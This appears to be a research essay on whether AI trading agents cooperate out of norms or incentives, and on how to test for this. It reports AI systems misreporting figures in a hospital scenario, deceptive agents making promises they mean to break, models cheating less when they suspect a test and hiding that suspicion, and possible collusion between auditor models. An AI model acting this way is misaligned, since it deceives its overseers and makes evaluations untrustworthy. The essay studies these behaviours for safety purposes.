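1. *Wording.* Two traders choose between Circle and Square. In some games they have promised each other Circle, in some Square, and in some nothing. The representation should follow the promise, whichever label it concerns, and be inactive when there is no promise.
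2. *Other people.* It should also be active when the model reads about a stranger who breaks such a promise.
3. *Incentives.* It should stay active when most traders break their promises and nobody can punish them. Otherwise it may represent only what others do or what pays.
4. *Effect.* Weakening it should make the model break more promises and object less when others break theirs.

The last test matters because an agent can understand an obligation without being guided by it. A con artist, for example, can understand promises very well and rely on his victims to keep theirs while he breaks his own.

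No published experiment seems to combine all four tests, though existing results bear on some of them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for fairness and four other moral concepts in 14 open models. Steering the models along these directions changed their moral answers predictably. These models evidently represent fairness, but the experiment doesn't show that they use that representation when playing games.

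The wording test is hard to pass. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's activity whether a moral question was about a rule or about consequences. It was always right on questions that followed familiar templates, but only 59 per cent of the time on newly worded ones, not much better than chance. A simple keyword detector scored 75 per cent. Shi therefore declines to call this internalised normative reasoning.

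To compare a model's judgments of others with its own choices, we need to ask about both in the same situation. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides a template by asking models whether an action is right, what people would do, and what the model itself would do. Researchers could record a model's activity during each question and look for patterns common to all three.

Some models do not always act on their own judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a hospital administrator called Dana, whose job depends on a bonus for keeping the average emergency-room wait below 30 minutes, when the true figure is 38. OLMo 3 7B judged that Dana should report 38, but when it was put in Dana's place, it entered 29 on 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that tempted it most, it acted against its own judgment about a fifth of the time. Llama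 3.1 8B also showed a gap between judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting weights, showed no detectable gap. Whether a model acts on its judgments can therefore depend on its later training.

Asking the two inconsistent models to think about what was at stake brought their choices closer to their judgments. For OLMo 3, this shifted choices towards the stated rule even when following it would harm someone who wasn't present. That looks more like rule-following than concern for others, but the rule was in the prompt, so the model may just have been following instructions.

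Some internal evidence also suggests that judging can be separate from acting. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in several open models, the direction for judging something wrong was largely distinct from the direction for refusing a request, though Llama's refusals seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), deceptive agents promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds but meant to do so in only 25 of them. A classifier that used the agents' internal activity ranked every sincere promise above every planned lie, while one that used only their messages ranked such pairs correctly about 65 per cent of the time. But the internal activity was recorded at the moment of decision, so the classifier may only have detected which action the agent was about to take. Even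 a sincere promise may reflect only the agent's expectation that it will benefit from keeping it.

A model guided by obligation could also fail the four tests, because it may not have a single representation of obligation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the overlap between directions for six kinds of moral concern, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions are related but far from identical. A search could also miss a representation that exists, just as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos failed to find their own direction again from fresh prompts.

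## When the reasons behind cooperation matter for trust

Researchers can't yet reliably infer an agent's reasons from its internal activity, so anyone who relies on an agent has to decide how much those reasons matter. We can judge this in the repeated swap by using the payoffs to calculate exactly when an agent that tracks incentives will stop cooperating.

### Two traders with the same record

Suppose a bookseller uses permanent retaliation and trades with two software agents, one incentive-tracking and one norm-guided. The norm-guided agent thinks traders ought to send the books they promised, as long as their partners do the same.

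With a continuation probability of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points to an agent and defecting is worth 14, so both agents send their books. We should expect either of them to keep a thousand bargains. So if the bookseller first thought an agent was equally likely to be either kind, she should still think so after the thousandth.

If the continuation probability falls to 0.4, perhaps because so many traders have joined the market that the same two rarely meet again, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5 points and defecting is worth 5 + 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 5.67. The incentive-tracking agent now keeps its book, while the norm-guided one still sends its book. By defecting, the incentive-tracking agent gains only 0.67 points but reduces the bookseller's expected total from 5 points to 0.67.

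Whether this should worry the bookseller depends on how often it happens and how much is at stake. Suppose she deals with 100 incentive-tracking agents, 95 of them at a continuation probability of 0.9 and five at 0.4. Full cooperation would be worth 2,875 points to her, and she would lose about 22 of those, less than 1 per cent, to the five defectors. If everything in those five relationships were worth 100 times as much, she would lose about 2,167 points out of 5,350, or 40 per cent, and she could not have foreseen this from her good experience with the other 95.

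Other changes can also separate the two agents, even if the continuation probability stays at 0.9:

| Change | Incentive-tracking agent | Norm-guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know which round is last | keeps its book in that round and gains 2 points | sends it |
| The partner would probably not notice a defection | keeps its book if the chance of discovery is below one in nine | sends it |
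| The new partner never retaliates | always keeps its book and expects 50 points instead of 30 | sends it, if it thinks the norm covers such partners |
| The rules don't cover the case | does whatever pays | has to work out what the norm requires |

The one in nine is the gain from keeping the book divided by the loss if the agent is discovered. Keeping the book gains the agent 2 points now. If discovered, it loses 2 points in each later round, and it expects nine more rounds, for a total loss of 18 points.

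Suppose a promised book gets soaked before the agent can post it, and the agreement doesn't mention condition. An agent that takes the promise literally might send the ruined book without comment, while one that understands why traders make such promises would tell its partner first. In this case, the agent needs some idea of what the rule is for, as well as treating it as binding.

The norm-guided agent in the table is also more steadfast than many people are, to judge by Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators.

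### Making self-interest enough

We could design the market so that any sensible agent will cooperate, instead of looking for agents with the right reasons. Kant thought something similar was possible in politics. He wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent.

In the swap, a fine can have the same effect on behavior as guilt. If a marketplace fines anyone who keeps a book while their partner sends one more than 2 points, sending becomes the best response to a partner who sends. This holds in every round, so it doesn't matter whether the traders will meet again, whether they know which round is last, or whether the partner ever retaliates. With the fine, the incentive-tracking agent behaves like the norm-guided one in all these cases.

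There are good reasons to take this approach. A marketplace can't inspect the motives of agents that other companies have built, and those motives might change when a company retrains its model. A fine works on all of them, provided they respond to payoffs. There is also good evidence that rules can make up for what agents lack. Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the gains from trade, and CoopEval's contracts and mediators brought almost universal cooperation once selection had removed the models that couldn't use them.

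Good motives don't remove the need for good incentives either. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with an example in which two agents run a service together. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. An agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 points if it chose the lower number or 2 points if both chose the same number.

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. This is the traveller's dilemma again, and in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2 points each. With many more quality levels, the 4 points would be tiny compared with the value of a good service, but the agents would still choose 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that a system of agents can fail terribly even if each agent almost perfectly shares our goals.

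### What the payoffs leave out

The same example shows a limit of incentive design. A penalty of 1.5 points for providing the worse part would make it stable for both agents to choose 7. But a designer who thought the agents cared only about quality would see no need for a penalty. To choose the right penalty, the designer must know what the agents want, which is part of what incentive design was supposed to let us ignore.

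Fines also depend on catching cheats. If the marketplace catches only one cheat in ten and the traders never meet again, the fine has to be more than 20 points to outweigh a gain of 2. But a trader whose parcel really did get lost might then have to pay that fine. Somebody also has to collect the fines, and if that is another agent, we need to know whether it would take a bribe from a trader.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can write down every case in advance. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves some situations uncovered, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete. An agreement to swap books may not cover water damage, a second copy with notes in the margin, or a partner whose owner has died. An agent that only tracks incentives will exploit any such gap if it gains by doing so.

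Payoffs can also leave out other people, such as the buyers in Calvano's market. Rare events are hard to plan for too. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and algorithmic traders played a major role. These traders had presumably caused little trouble on most other days.

Incentive design is therefore most convincing where there are few possible actions, someone can check them, and everyone affected has a say in the rules. A book swap comes close to meeting these conditions, but negotiating on behalf of a hospital doesn't, so it makes sense to ask what else we could learn about an agent before relying on it for that job.

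### Testing for competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, in their *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence, identify three obstacles to finding out whether a model responds to morally relevant considerations. First, a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the *facsimile problem*. Second, moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, only some of them moral. Third, moral views differ between cultures, but people all over the world use the same models.

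Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, explained some of the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). Models' training data already includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so testers need new ones, such as the team's example involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also ask the same question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to a multiple-choice question and an open one. Finally, they should vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, planning a surprise party usually makes it fine to lie to your spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference.

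To test the two trading agents, we could keep the promise fixed and vary the day of the week, the layout of the prompt, the chance of discovery and whether the partner has released the agent from its promise. The norm-guided agent should respond only to the release, while the incentive-tracking agent should also respond to the chance of discovery.

The team argues that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is plausible, since no tester can try every situation, and an agent that responds to the right considerations should also respond to them in new cases. But competence at judging isn't enough for reliable performance, because a model may not act on its judgments, as OLMo 3 often didn't in the hospital scenario. May himself doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

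### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

An agent can't be guided by a promise if it doesn't notice that it has made one. In most moral tests the agent doesn't have to notice such things, because whoever wrote the test has already picked out the facts that matter. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used such ready-made scenarios.

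In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of scenario. They gave six models 12 published moral dilemmas and asked which features of each matter morally, how much, why, what follows from them, and what else one would need to know. They also recruited 22 members of the public to answer, and chose the best human answer for each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

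No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five questions. GPT-4o did best, beating the human answers on four. The statistical model implies that judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 58 per cent of the time when comparing how well the answers identified the relevant features.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories, taking out morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. Three models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 41 per cent of these comparisons, down from about 53 per cent on the published dilemmas. Gemini 1.5 Flash won about 45 per cent and DeepSeek V3 about 47 per cent. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, so their difficulty seems to have been noticing what was relevant.

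The new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, so we can't tell whether the irrelevant details caused the drop or whether the models had seen the published dilemmas before. The judges may also have reacted to style. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in this experiment. Philosophical training may not help, or the judges, most of whom were not philosophers, may not have recognised when it did.

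The models are also old by now. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses a more recent benchmark and attributes part of that benchmark's pessimistic result to how its scoring rules were worded and what they left out. It finds that current models can identify moral facts in structured dilemmas and weigh them reasonably, but it leaves open whether they can do so in messier settings. Trading agents usually work in messier settings, where an agent's promise may be one line in a long exchange about postage and the agent has to recognise that the line matters.

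All of these tests need a standard of good moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues used people as the standard, which may not be very demanding. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values a model should have. This would avoid some disputes about whose morality to test for, but a perfectly coherent agent could still have terrible values.

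### A list of properties

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that testing models on more prisoner's dilemmas is unlikely to help. The games are too simple, the models have probably read about them, and irrelevant changes in framing affect how the models play. Cooperation may also just show that an agent is bad at pursuing its goals. An agent that cooperates at 0.4 because it miscalculated the payoffs looks the same as one that is keeping its word, but its next version may calculate them correctly and stop cooperating.

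Tilli suggests studying the properties that produce cooperation separately. Researchers would measure how much of a property an agent has and, in other experiments, how that property affects the results when agents interact. The list has 27 properties in five groups, covering motives, models of other agents, communication and commitments, norms, and strategy. Several of them bear directly on the two traders:

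- *Accountability* includes whether an agent assumes that its reputation will matter. This could explain why both traders cooperate at 0.9.
- *Trustworthiness* is about whether an agent keeps commitments even at a cost, which only the norm-guided trader does at 0.4.
- *Normative compliance* is the tendency to follow norms that the agent has identified. Tilli notes that researchers may need to distinguish instrumental compliance, where an agent is strategically avoiding the consequences of breaking a norm, from compliance that doesn't depend on such calculation.
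- *Third-party sanctioning* is about how actively an agent upholds norms by punishing others.

The distinction between kinds of compliance is close to, but not quite the same as, the one between incentive-tracking and norm-guided agents. The driver who brakes because the car in front did is neither strategically avoiding anything nor guided by a norm.

Measuring one property at a time lets researchers use many different tasks, some of which an agent may not recognise as tests. But the list of properties may leave out something important, or the properties may combine in unexpected ways. Tilli would therefore still use simulated games to check predictions about agents whose properties researchers have already measured.

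### Agents that suspect a test

Lowering the continuation probability to 0.4 makes the two traders behave differently only if they believe the situation is real. Suppose the incentive-tracking agent expects a 10-point penalty for defecting in a test, perhaps because its developers would retrain it. It gains 0.67 points by defecting, so it will cooperate if it thinks the chance of a test is above about 7 per cent. A tester would then mistake it for the norm-guided agent.

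Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic reported on automated audits of its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the findings. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

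A model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, describes British government tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

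In some cases the suspicion clearly matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34 per cent of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. These are quick, tentative results from a single environment, but they are what we would expect from an agent that behaves better when it thinks someone is watching.

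Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so test results don't always overstate how well a model behaves in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it what the test measured changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

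The two results may be consistent. The line that peralice added told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. If that reconciles the results, what a model thinks the testers want matters more than whether it suspects a test.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can make it safer. If it can never tell a test from real use, it has to behave well in both, like a driver who thinks any junction might have a camera. But this only gives the agent another incentive to cooperate, and the incentive disappears if the agent learns to tell the difference.

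### Norms as a target

If reasons matter, developers also have to decide which reasons they want an agent to have. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that most work on AI alignment aims to satisfy human preferences. They say this work assumes that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational machines should do the same, and that an aligned machine maximises the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They reject all of these assumptions and argue that AI systems should instead follow norms appropriate to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its norms.

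One of their arguments is that behaviour doesn't reveal preferences without further assumptions. Many systems that learn from people assume that the chance of a person choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × the option's expected utility),

where β measures how reliably the person chooses what they prefer. Suppose a trader values sending a book at 2 and keeping it at 1. With β at 1, the formula predicts that she sends it 73 per cent of the time. But it makes the same prediction if we reverse the signs, so that she values sending at −2 and keeping at −1, and β is −1. She would then prefer to keep the book but tend to choose what she likes less. This is a silly explanation of her behaviour, and we rule it out by assuming that people aren't like that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't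 rule it out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single number can't represent everything a person cares about. People may be unable to rank two options because they have no common scale for, say, a friendship and a salary. They also often work out what they prefer by thinking about their reasons. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to put everything on one scale.

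The difference matters in practice when a trading agent's owner wants to cheat. If the agent matched its owner's preferences, it would keep the book when the owner was happy to break a promise and could get away with it. An agent that followed the norms of an honest broker would bargain hard for its owner but still send the book. Other traders would have good reason to prefer dealing with the second agent, and owners might too, for the same reason that people hire solicitors who are bound by professional rules.

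Choosing norms as the target doesn't settle why an agent follows them, though. A developer could write excellent rules for brokers and then train an agent by rewarding it whenever a grader saw it follow them. The agent might follow the rules only when it expects a grader to be looking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues intend their paper as a broad research agenda and don't claim to prove any of these points.

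### When norms make things worse

An agent that treats norms as binding may also punish those who break them. Stastny and colleagues include punishment in their formal definition of a norm. A norm, as they define it, has three parts, each of which can go wrong: the behaviour it prescribes, a rule for judging whether someone has departed from it, and a policy for responding when they have.

Suppose two agents cooperate at a continuation probability of 0.9 and both use permanent retaliation. In each round there is a 10% chance that one of them misreads a delivery record and wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. With this risk, each expects about 20.5 points instead of 30. Incentive-tracking agents can make this mistake too, but both would gain by starting again, and neither needs to establish who was at fault. Two norm-guided agents might instead each insist that the other apologise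 first.

Agents with different norms can feud even when they don't misread each other, as some of Stastny's agents did. Stastny and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where countries' disagreements about fairness hinder an agreement that would benefit them all.

Stubbornness can also be useful, as it is for responders in the ultimatum game. If everyone knew that a trading agent would punish cheating even at a loss to itself, they would have less reason to cheat it. But if the agent misjudges a case, the same stubbornness can prolong a pointless quarrel.

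The content of the norm also matters. If Vaid's agents were following a norm when they copied accepted cheats, it was a bad one. An agent that had internalized such a norm would be harder to correct than one that cheated for points, because changing the points might not stop it from cheating.

Loyalty among sellers is another example. Calvano's pricing programs stopped colluding when they gave little weight to future profits. Sellers that felt bound to protect each other's profits would have kept prices high, just as the norm-guided trader keeps sending its book at 0.4, so customers would be better off with sellers that cared only about profit.

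Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we sometimes want AI systems not to cooperate, and that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between them. If one model checks another's work, a general norm of helping fellow agents could lead it to overlook mistakes. Role-based norms might prevent this, since an auditor's role includes reporting what it finds. But whoever writes these norms would have to say plainly that this duty comes before loyalty to other agents, and then test whether the auditor still reports a model that has always cooperated with it.
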